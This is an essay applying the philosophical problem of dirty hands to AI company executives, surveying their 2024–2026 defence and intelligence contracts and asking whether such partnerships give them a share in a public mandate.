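# AI executives, national-security partnerships and the problem of dirty hands

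## What the dirty-hands problem is and why it is asked of AI executives

In moral and political philosophy, a person has dirty hands when they rightly do something that is still morally wrong in order to secure a great public good or prevent a disaster. Philosophers mostly discuss this problem in relation to presidents, ministers and generals. But since 2024 the leading AI companies have taken defence and intelligence contracts and described their work as necessary to national security, so the problem now arises for their executives too.

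Suppose the chief executive of an AI company lies to staff and customers, telling them that the company's model plays no part in a certain intelligence operation. When the truth comes out, the executive agrees that lying is wrong but says that national security required it, because an honest answer would have led to deaths. A defence minister who told the same lie for the same reason could offer a defence that philosophers have argued over for fifty years. Whether the executive can offer it too depends on what makes it available to the minister.

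### Walzer's two cases

The modern debate starts with *Political Action* (1973), by the American political theorist Michael Walzer. He took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently, and Walzer thought nobody could. Other philosophers, including R. B. Brandt, had argued that careful calculation will always show some course of action to be the right one, so nobody ever has to do wrong. Walzer thought this made the problem too easy, and offered two stories.

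In one of Walzer's examples, a decent candidate is running in an election that we are to assume he ought to win. To win, he must promise a dishonest ward boss, who controls local votes, school-construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate hates the idea, and not only because the man makes him feel unclean. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals. He may also suspect that the bargain tempts him because it would help his own career. Walzer thinks that if the election matters enough, he should make the deal anyway, and that his supporters should want him in particular to make it because he knows what is wrong with it.

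In the other story, a politician wins office on a promise to end a long colonial war and goes to negotiate in the colonial capital, which terrorists are bombing. He must first decide whether to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within 24 hours. He orders the torture, though he believes that torture is always wrong and said so often and angrily in his campaign.

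In both stories the act is right on balance but still a wrong. Walzer explains this using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between a justification, which typically denies any fault, and an excuse, which admits it. The politician with dirty hands justifies the act and also admits fault. Hamlet does the same when he says he must be cruel only to be kind, since his purpose is kind but the act is still cruel.

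Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for the guilt, debt or duty of repair left after a justified wrong. Walzer insists that this is more than feeling bad, and he illustrates the point with firing squads that load a few rifles with blanks so that no soldier knows whether he has killed. If the execution is just, the blanks spare innocent soldiers a painful feeling, and there is nothing wrong with using them. But suppose one soldier believes that the prisoner is innocent and shoots anyway, for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, he never took his belief seriously. An executive who has moral objections to a military operation, and who would rather not find out whether the company's model contributed to it, is seeking the same comfort.

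Walzer wants the guilty politician to receive a definite penalty for a definite crime. He distrusts leaders who tell us how much they suffer, because they are deciding their own punishment, but he admits that hardly anyone is in a position to impose the penalty. He also notes Robert Nozick's less emotional suggestion that what remains may be a duty to make reparations. Later writers disagree about the punishment. In their survey of the debate, *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (2023), Nick and de Wijze report Neil Levy's objection that a politician with no real chance to act morally isn't blameworthy, which would make punishment unjust. De Wijze himself proposes "tragic-remorse", an emotion that acknowledges both the violation and the circumstances that forced it, and that pushes the agent to explain and repair.

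Whichever of these is right, a chief executive who says "national security required it" and then carries on as though nothing had happened is pleading innocence, not dirty hands.

### What an office supplies

Walzer asks why anyone should single out politicians, given that other entrepreneurs also hustle, lie and intrigue. He answers that politicians act on our behalf, even in our name, rather than merely catering to our interests. They also rule over us, and they use or threaten violence. The head of an AI company seems to belong with the "other entrepreneurs". Walzer allows in passing that people can also get their hands dirty in private life, but he thinks politics poses the problem most dramatically.

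Holding office also changes the moral consequences of refusing. Walzer says a leader who keeps clean hands may fail "the duties of his office", because the office makes him responsible for outcomes. The rest of us probably have a right to stay out of positions in which we might have to do terrible things. Giorgini (2023), in *Machiavellian Variations, or When Moral Convictions and Political Duties Collide*, concludes that people who want clean hands should keep out of politics, since politicians bear responsibility for the ultimate decisions. Walzer and Nick disagree about whether a politician who refuses keeps clean hands. In an interview that Nick and de Wijze cite, Walzer says such a politician abandons the duty to protect citizens but doesn't get dirty hands. Nick thinks that by then it is too late to keep clean hands, because either choice violates something important.

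Political office brings a duty to protect particular people. In *Dirty Hands Defended*, Eggert (2023) suspects that this duty is the real reason politicians face the dirty-hands problem. Their commitment to the community they represent requires them to give special weight to what happens to it. Chief executives have commitments to shareholders, staff and customers, but it isn't obvious that any of these amounts to a duty to keep a country safe.

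An office also carries limited authority to act for those people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* gives the example of a creditor who authorizes someone to collect a debt. The creditor has not authorized torture, even if torture is the only way to get the money. The entry doubts that politicians are so different from the debt collector, and in particular that citizens who oppose a dirty act have somehow authorized it. Others, including David Archard and Miriam Thalos, treat citizens as the ultimate authors of what their leaders do.

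Ministers also answer to voters and legislatures, and when they do wrong in the public's name, the public can take on the duty to make amends. De Wijze argues that all citizens, including dissenters, should contribute to restitution for their leaders' dirty acts, perhaps through higher taxes. Even if this is unfair to dissenters, it gives the victims someone to seek restitution from. A public mandate is authority that a recognised public procedure confers and for which its holder must answer to the community. The minister in the invented case has one, and the main dispute is whether the executive has any share in it.

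### The narrowing to supreme emergency

Walzer's 1973 paper says that it is often right to get one's hands dirty in politics. His later work is far more restrictive. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a "supreme emergency" could justify even the deliberate bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory looked likely, but that the later bombing was simply immoral. Lund's *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (2011), which defends the doctrine as tightly limited, requires that indiscriminate attacks be necessary to avoid a defeat that is both imminent and morally disastrous. By 2004, Walzer wrote that dirty hands are impermissible unless "the ongoingness of the community" is at stake.

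That threshold is probably not meant for every case. Read strictly, it would rule out both of the original stories, since a community can survive a lost election and even bombs in some apartment buildings. But Walzer explained in the same interview that he had meant the high bar for gross violations of the rules of war. When de Wijze suggested that the threshold must then be lower in civilian or peacetime cases, Walzer agreed, adding that the issue is of the same sort. An executive defending a peacetime lie told to protect an operation therefore faces a less demanding test than one defending help with an attack on civilians.

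It also matters whose survival is in question. Walzer argued in 1977 that an individual may not attack innocent people even to save their own life, while political communities seem to have larger prerogatives. He admitted he wasn't sure he could explain the difference. On that view, a company would have to appeal to the country's survival rather than its own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Walzer's concept of supreme emergency conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life, which are very different reasons to kill. Primoratz finds the standard too vague and proposes a much less permissive one, under which deliberately killing civilians is "almost absolutely wrong". Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, objects that Walzer limits dirty hands in war to intentional killing, and argues that leaders who merely foresee the deaths of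 innocent people are already in the same predicament. If Neu is right, the dirty-hands problem applies more readily to suppliers of military technology, who rarely intend anyone's death but can often foresee some.

### Two ways of denying the problem

Many philosophers think there is no dilemma here. In *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007), Kai Nielsen asks whether people who take horrible measures to avoid even worse evils are guilty of moral crimes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that someone who faces two evils should always choose the lesser, and does no wrong by choosing it, even though they will probably feel guilty.

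Walzer had partly anticipated this. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, welcome guilty feelings because they make people slow to break good rules. Walzer pointed out that politicians who accept utilitarianism will believe they have done nothing wrong, and so will tend to lose the guilty feelings meant to restrain them. That is a problem for utilitarianism, but it doesn't show that the guilt is deserved.

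Eggert has a better argument, based on a bystander who permissibly diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. The good of saving the five justifies the act but has no bearing on the one person's right not to be killed, so the bystander still infringes that right and may owe an apology and some effort at repair. This works well where a particular person has a claim, as the tortured prisoner does, but it is harder to say who should get the apology for the school contracts. The conclusion is also weaker than Walzer's, since a sceptic could accept the duty to compensate and still reject the word "guilt".

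Absolutists also deny that the problem exists. They hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences, so a leader who refuses to order one has clean hands and a leader who gives the order is an ordinary wrongdoer. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant all counted lying among these acts, which would defeat both the executive's plea and the minister's. Most modern absolutists rule out fewer acts, chiefly the intentional killing of innocent people. Walzer replies that absolutists refuse to think about what it would mean for the heavens to fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, records a move toward absolutism by Henry Shue, a long-standing opponent of torture. He once allowed that torture might be permissible in extreme cases, but later dismissed the ticking-bomb stories behind that concession as "dreamland".

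The comparison with a minister matters for those who agree with Walzer that an act can be necessary and still wrong. On Nielsen's view, the executive doesn't need public office to be justified, as long as he or she correctly judges which evil is the lesser. And if the absolutists are right that the act is always forbidden, holding office would not justify it.

### Payment, instruction, authorization and power

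"Partnership" with a government can mean several things that people often confuse. Payment shows that the state wanted something and someone was willing to sell it, but not that the seller acts for the nation. The state pays the person who cleans a ministry's windows, for example, and nobody thinks the cleaner acts for it.

If an agency told the executive to keep the operation secret, the lie was at least not the executive's own idea. But the instruction doesn't make the executive part of the state, just as a court order to hand over records doesn't make a bank part of the court. Nor does it settle whether the executive is guilty, as the soldier on the firing squad shows.

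Authorization means that the state has empowered someone to act on its behalf within set limits. A debt collector has similar authority from a creditor, but a window cleaner hired by a ministry doesn't act on the ministry's behalf. An executive who claims a share in a public mandate because a public body has hired the company is claiming a *borrowed mandate*. That claim requires some kind of authorization, and being paid for a service isn't enough.

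A company can hold power like a state's without a state's authorization. If an army came to depend on one company's model, the head of that company could affect who lives and who dies by withdrawing it, regardless of what any official had paid for or approved. A firm in that position is a quasi-state actor, meaning it holds powers usually reserved for states. Among Walzer's reasons for singling out politicians are that they act in our name, rule over us and use violence. Authorization bears on the first reason and power on the other two, and an executive might have either one without the other.

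Much of the disagreement about AI executives is about which of these relations should count. On one view, security work gives executives a real share in a public mandate, so they face the same dilemma as a minister and bear the same guilt. On another, a contract is a sale and the executive remains a private person, so a wrong done to fulfil the contract is an ordinary wrong rather than a case of dirty hands. A third view holds that anyone with enough power over other people's safety can get dirty hands, with or without a public mandate. A fourth is that partnerships mainly make it harder to say who must answer for harm, because the firm and the state can each blame the other. This is an instance of what Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands.

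## What AI companies do for defence and intelligence agencies

At the start of 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbade customers to use its models for "military and warfare". By the end of February 2026 it had agreed that its engineers could work inside the US military's combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations around the world. Most of its rivals moved in the same direction, but on different terms, and any claim to a borrowed mandate depends on those terms.

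### From bans to contracts

OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, though it kept a rule against using its models to hurt people or develop weapons. Three more announcements came within about a month of each other at the end of that year. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, exempted American national-security agencies and their contractors from its own ban on military use. Anthropic joined with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, to offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. OpenAI teamed up with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones.

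The companies had quite different roles in these deals. Meta's main decision was whether to permit military use at all, because an agency that has downloaded a model can run it without Meta's help. Anthropic reached its military users through another firm, Palantir. OpenAI was helping to build part of an air-defence system.

In February 2025 Google withdrew its pledge not to apply AI to surveillance or to technology meant mainly to injure people. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes this reversal alongside OpenAI's. Five months later the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) hired four of the leading developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms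 to expand military use of AI* that each contract was worth up to $200 million. The firms were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps by itself. The Pentagon didn't say which missions these would support.

### What the July 2025 agreements contain

Much of what the public knows about these agreements comes from a lawsuit. The Intercept, an investigative news outlet, sued for the contract records under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The outlet obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, and published its findings in September 2026.

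All four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". According to The Intercept, these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

AI companies supply the Pentagon with their best language models, brief officials on how well the models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. The Pentagon may in return give them test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and its own plans and strategies. The stated hope is for "iterative refinement" of the models in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A firm that sells office software to an army seldom learns this much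 about what the army wants to do. An executive whose company receives such briefings can't easily claim ignorance of the general purpose, even if they don't know about a particular operation.

Part of the work is teaching. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as games. Google also promised seminars on "responsible AI" and briefings on how America's adversaries use AI.

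The companies also agreed to hold "threat ideation exercises" and predict the dangers that coming models might pose, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She thinks their forecasts have offered little evidence and have tended to stress risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She would rather the public relied on independent assessments. The government can do some of these itself, since the Commerce Department runs an AI testing institute. But developers see their next models before anyone else does, so officials who want early warning will have to depend partly on the companies.

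Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, concludes from the documents that company engineers are "working in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published wording supports her claim that they work closely together. It doesn't show what any company built, because later versions of the contracts added deliverables and the government redacted the descriptions.

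### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial AI models refuse some requests that a military customer might want fulfilled. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, won't help rank targets for a drone strike. The Intercept found a clause in an updated version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, under which the company would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The clause defined these as models designed for national-security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

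OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this wording reached the final contract. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, an OpenAI spokesman said the Pentagon had proposed the wording and agreed to remove it after the company rejected it.

There are some reasons to doubt this. The Intercept asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon then confirmed that the version with the disputed clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation. Days later the lawyer said the document wasn't the final version and the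 correct one would follow, but couldn't say when.

Neither side disputes that the Pentagon made the request, but the denial may still be true. Agencies do sometimes release the wrong file, and a signature on "P00003" doesn't prove which text of P00003 the parties saw. But the Pentagon said only that the phrase appears in no "active" contract, so it could have appeared in an earlier one that the parties have since replaced. The next version, which OpenAI signed on 27 February, has the same heading about Mission Models, and the government has redacted everything beneath it. The Intercept discloses in both articles that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

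Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably meant a model with few safeguards or none. That is a guess, and a milder reading is possible, since a filter meant for the general public might stop an analyst from summarizing a report on explosives. OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models, and it could truthfully say so of a model that refuses less often than ChatGPT does. Still, the request matters because it affects who decides. Once the parties have signed a contract and no company employee is watching, a refusal is one of the few ways the company's judgement can still affect what happens, so a model that refuses less often leaves more of the decision to the official using it.

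### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

OpenAI's agreement of 27 February put its models on classified networks. xAI had already signed a similar deal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models*. Anthropic had refused to go ahead without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a "supply-chain risk", a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security.

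On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with a much longer list of companies. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports count seven because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after its first press release (Breaking Defense, 2026). The eight don't all do the same work. NVIDIA is best known for chips, Oracle and Amazon Web Services mostly rent out computing, and Reflection is a start-up that makes open models.

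*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would put the systems to "lawful operational use". *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Senator Warren's office, 2026) quoted a fuller statement of the aim, which included helping to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". That could cover anything from summarising intelligence reports faster to recommending whom to attack.

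Far more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the platform, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million staff had used the platform by then, up from 1.3 million in May.

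Most of what AI companies do for defence and intelligence agencies sounds like ordinary office work. The Department of War announced its version of ChatGPT as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work" such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can use it for jobs like filling out travel forms. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Pentagon officials both said in background talks that they didn't want to use GenAI.mil models for combat. Some users find the platform limited. One official told Vincent they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems.

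The Pentagon spent the summer replacing Claude on its classified systems. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By Michael's account, then, the Pentagon did for a time depend on a single supplier in the way that would make a firm a quasi-state actor, and it has been working to end that dependence. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 20 November Morse wrote that the full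 court would probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

OpenAI's February agreement doesn't cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a new contract. By April, though, the NSA had access to a restricted model with advanced hacking abilities, apparently Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a risk the month before. On the day of the May agreements, Michael explained this by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment".

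### What the company decides and what the state decides

AI companies mostly sell defence and intelligence agencies access to their models. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, the company decides which model to offer and what safeguards to build into it, and the Pentagon decides who uses it and for what. OpenAI said in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its safeguards there would support "all lawful uses" and that the military's data would stay inside the government's systems. Keeping the data there protects secrets, but it probably also means that the company sees little of what its users do.

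Selling access can still contribute to killing, so how closely a company works with the state is a poor guide to how much harm its product may help to do. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military partly through Palantir's software, which is not the closest form of partnership. Yet The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

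A company that adapts a model for the military is more involved. The Pentagon chooses the problems and may supply the test data, while the company decides how to train the model. The company also decides what the model will refuse to do, unless it has given up that control in negotiations. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the filters and checks it runs around the model. The argument over refusal rates was about this division of labour. An executive who approves a model built for a military task has made a choice about that task, unlike one who sells the same chatbot to everyone.

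Some companies also send people. Under OpenAI's February amendment, its engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and they can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents these engineers, along with safety researchers who also hold security clearances, as a safeguard because they keep the company's own staff "in the loop". They may both help the government and check how it uses the system, but it isn't clear how much they could do if they saw something wrong. OpenAI employs them and can presumably recall them, but the state grants their clearances, runs the operation and controls what they may repeat. An engineer could therefore learn of a use that OpenAI's chief executive isn't cleared to hear about.

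The amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which might settle some of this, but the government has redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received for Google and xAI. The government had yet to release those companies' classified-network contracts, so the missing section doesn't show that they have no oversight.

A company that advises on threats has no control over operations. It chooses what to tell officials and which dangers to emphasize, and officials decide whether to believe it. OpenAI also does this outside the July 2025 agreement. In April 2026 it briefed federal agencies and the Five Eyes allies (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on a new cybersecurity model, and demonstrated it to about 50 government cyber defenders in Washington. The occasion was also a sales pitch. Axios'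 *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes companies and agencies as "clamoring" for such tools.

Advice may be the most influential of the companies' ties to these agencies, though it looks harmless beside a posting to a combatant command. Someone who pleads necessity relies on a judgement of how serious a threat is, which a minister usually gets from public servants. If a company helped persuade the government that a threat was grave, and its chief executive later says the threat left no choice, the executive is relying partly on the company's own forecast.

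None of the wording that The Intercept and OpenAI have published empowers a company to act in the government's name. The companies build, supply, assist and advise, and officials give the orders. The redacted passages could contain something different, and a posted engineer may come close to exercising the state's powers in practice. The Army went further in 2025 by commissioning a few technology executives as reserve officers, but this gave their firms no authority.

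### What the companies gain

The July 2025 contracts are too small to explain much by themselves. OpenAI's is worth at most $200 million over two years. According to Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026, its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of that year, so a two-year contract of that size would bring in little more in total than the company now takes in each day. Anthropic was much smaller when it signed, but its revenue was already $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If its contract also ran for two years, an even quarterly share of the maximum would have been less than 2% of that quarter's revenue.

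In September 2026, OpenAI and the federal government's purchasing agency announced in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* that public bodies at every level would pay half the usual price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month.

The companies may have motives other than public spirit. Businesses often use discounts to win customers, and the Pentagon's budget is close to a trillion dollars a year, so a small contract may be worth having for the larger ones that could follow. The companies may also want influence. OpenAI said in February that by joining GenAI.mil it could "help shape the technical norms" for the government's use of AI.

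For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracting. They preferred deals that were collaborative, flexible and quick to award. The 2025 agreements, with their prototypes and rounds of refinement, look a lot like what those firms wanted.

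The executives talk mostly about defending democracies, and some of them surely mean it. But their motives don't determine whether they have a public mandate. Ministers hold public office even though they draw salaries and often enjoy power, and working for free would not make a contractor a public official.

### NATO as a comparison

The same companies also work for bodies other than the US government. In *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, Tucker (2026) reported in November that NATO operators had built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help during an exercise. OpenAI thus provides NATO with both access and hands-on assistance, as it does for the Pentagon.

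NATO can decide how its own staff use a model, but the US government decides which allies may have the most capable ones. In the months before the alliance's July 2026 summit, Washington swung between restricting exports of these models and widening allied access to them, which frustrated European governments, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. NATO has some protection against this because its command-and-control platform, the NATO version of Palantir's Maven, can run any AI model. NATO gives those of Meta and the French company Mistral as examples.

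An American executive who claimed that voters had indirectly authorised the company to supply a model to NATO would have to specify which voters. NATO has 32 member countries but no electorate of its own, and the US government, which decides whether the company may supply the model, answers only to American voters.

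## The view that security work gives executives a public mandate

The view that AI executives can share in a public mandate starts from the example of unelected officials such as undercover police officers. An officer who spends months lying to a suspect does so on the public's behalf, and if the lies are necessary and still wrong, the officer seems to have dirty hands in much the same way as a minister. If a detective can act for the public without winning an election, perhaps a chief executive can too, once a security agency has enlisted the company.

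The argument has four steps:

1. Dirty-hands reasoning fits people who act for a public and have charge of its safety.
2. Anyone whom such people authorize to do part of that work also acts for the public, within the limits of the task.
3. Security agencies have authorized AI executives to do part of that work.
4. So dirty-hands reasoning fits AI executives too, within the same limits.

The conclusion would cover only decisions within the task the agency set, not everything an executive does with the country's interests in mind. An executive who wins this argument can plead necessity as a minister can, but is still open to blame and must bear the guilt a minister would.

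### What Altman, Amodei and Karp have claimed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024 that either the United States and its allies will lead a global AI that spreads the benefits, or authoritarian governments and movements will use AI to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. AllSides' *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024) reproduces the opening, where he describes these two futures. In an interview the day before for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he said the democratic world needed "to win here" and complained that officials weren't taking the matter seriously enough.

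The main actors in this picture are countries. Altman was urging governments to act, though Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* that he also set out steps for private companies. Neither is a claim to act for the United States. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. That comes closer to claiming authority, but it is a journalist's reading and concerns authority over the companies' own conduct, not the nation's defence. According to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, Altman also warned on David Senra's podcast against a few powerful firms dominating the technology, in remarks that many took as a dig at Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

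The Post article appeared about a year before OpenAI's Pentagon contract, so the contract did not give Altman his sense of national purpose.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he favoured using AI to defend democracies except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. Both essays recommend a strategy to governments and give companies a supporting role. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei refused the Pentagon two uses of Claude but accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not to private companies.

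Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, makes the strongest claim of duty. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley owes a debt to the country that made its rise possible, and that its engineers are obliged to help defend it. Even if they are right, a debt gives the debtor no authority over the creditor's affairs, just as owing a bank money doesn't entitle a borrower to sign letters on the bank's behalf.

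Karp claims a duty to the nation, and Altman and Amodei claim something milder, but none of them claims authority to act for the nation. They also don't make a dirty-hands argument in these writings, so the four-step argument has to come from philosophy. They defend security work as right and admit no wrong in it, which in Austin's terms is a plain justification.

### Authorization without office

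In 2018, the philosopher Miriam Thalos offered an account of dirty hands that helps the view considerably. Thalos thinks the usual definition, doing wrong in order to do right, leads to confusion, and instead treats dirty hands as a kind of discomfort. People feel it when they act on behalf of others who have authorized them and the job requires something correct but distasteful. A bailiff who evicts a family under a valid court order might be an example. The bailiff still feels the discomfort, even if the responsibility belongs to the people the bailiff acts for.

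This argument doesn't require anyone to hold elected office. The bailiff could work for a private firm, and so could an AI executive, as long as someone with the standing to authorize the work had done so. Like David Archard, Thalos traces political acts back to citizens, though Nick and de Wijze note that Archard and Thalos disagree about how much responsibility citizens bear as a result.

However, if the act is correct and merely distasteful, the executive has no wrong to answer for, and dirty hands are only a feeling. Walzer used the firing squad to argue that guilt has to be more than a feeling. Thalos's account may also shift responsibility from executives to voters in a way that suits executives. An executive could say that the decision was very hard and refer any victims to the voters, who may never have heard of the contract.

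A defender of the view can avoid this by borrowing only part of the account. They can take from Thalos the idea that authorization is what matters, whether or not it comes with an office, and keep Walzer's idea that a justified act may still wrong someone. This seems to be the best version of the view, and some related ideas appear in the literature. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2024), in *Policing, undercover policing and 'dirty hands'*, discuss Christopher Nathan's criticism of a model of undercover policing on which officers inevitably face situations where anything they do is morally problematic. Nathan objects that the model makes wrongful acts central to the job. Nick (2019) argues in a doctoral thesis that political leaders work within a network of other politicians and public officials, many of whom also get their hands dirty.

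These are all people inside the state, but their cases show that dirty-hands reasoning can apply to someone who holds no high office.

### Is there something special about leaders?

Walzer might resist even that extension. In later work quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that no government can leave the whole community at risk while some action, even an immoral one, would reduce the danger. He says that political leaders exist to protect the community and that this is "their first task".

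The entry describes this as puzzling, because in an emergency the duties of a role normally give way to deeper moral demands. A museum guard's job is to keep visitors behind the rope, for example, but in a fire the guard should let them run across it. In a dirty-hands case, the leader's role instead overrides a deep moral prohibition. Very few roles could have that power, and the entry expresses doubt that even political office does.

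This is a serious problem for the argument about executives. If leaders have such power at all, it comes from being responsible for the whole community's survival. An agency that hires a company to build a translation model doesn't hand over that responsibility. The argument starts with people who both act for a public and are responsible for its safety, but it extends only the first of these roles to executives.

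To fill the gap, a defender would have to say that the agency gave the company part of the protective duty itself. A firm that monitors a country's power grid for cyberattacks around the clock, with orders to shut out intruders, has taken on something like that duty, but a firm whose chatbot helps soldiers with their travel forms has not.

Drawing on Bernard Williams's discussion of the audience for political philosophy, Hall (2026) argues in *Seductions of power* that the theory of dirty hands may encourage irresponsibility. This would be ironic, because many writers on political ethics think that, given the demands of high office, leaders are irresponsible if they refuse to use force when the situation requires it. If Hall is right, the danger is probably greater with executives, who would be told that they may commit serious wrongs for the nation but would have no parliament to face afterwards.

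### What an agency can pass on

The step from agency to company depends on what authorization does. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, offers a theory of how one agent (the principal) acts through another (the proxy), as a landlord sells a house through an estate agent. On this theory, the principal transfers a power to act by authorizing the proxy, and counts as the author of whatever the proxy does within the limits of that power. Either party can be an organization. Garcia-Godinez gives the example of CoreCivic, a private prison company, acting for the American state, so his theory allows for the relationship the view needs, in which a company acts for the state.

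But he distinguishes a proxy from someone who provides a service for pay. An employer may have to bear the costs of what an employee does, but on his account the employee remains the author of their own conduct. He also holds that a proxy only has to carry out the task, not serve the principal's best interests. This widens the gap just described, since a company could be a good proxy for an agency without a general duty to keep the country safe.

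No published clause lets the companies act in the government's name, so the Pentagon's agreements look much more like paid service than this sort of authorization. Garcia-Godinez allows that authorization can rest on informal norms, so a defender could argue that officials and executives may have an understanding that doesn't appear in a contract. But he also says that a state can authorize others only as its constitution permits, and an informal understanding between a general and a chief executive can't replace that permission.

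The chain between the public and the executive is also long. Citizens elect a government, the Pentagon contracts with a company, and the company's board appoints its chief executive. Anthropic's models reached some military users through Palantir, which adds another link. Length alone doesn't break the chain, because Garcia-Godinez lets proxies authorize further proxies unless the original power rules it out. But each link has to be an authorization, so an ordinary sale at any point does break it. Martin Hollis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces political authority to the people through actors "duly appointed within a legitimate state", but OpenAI's board appointed Altman.

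Foreign governments may not care about any of this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers viewed AlphaGo, the system built by Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. They treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The paper also notes that adversaries may believe in close links between Washington and AI developers that don't exist. Foreign opinion is therefore poor evidence of a mandate, though it may expose an executive to some of the dangers of public office without giving them any of its authority.

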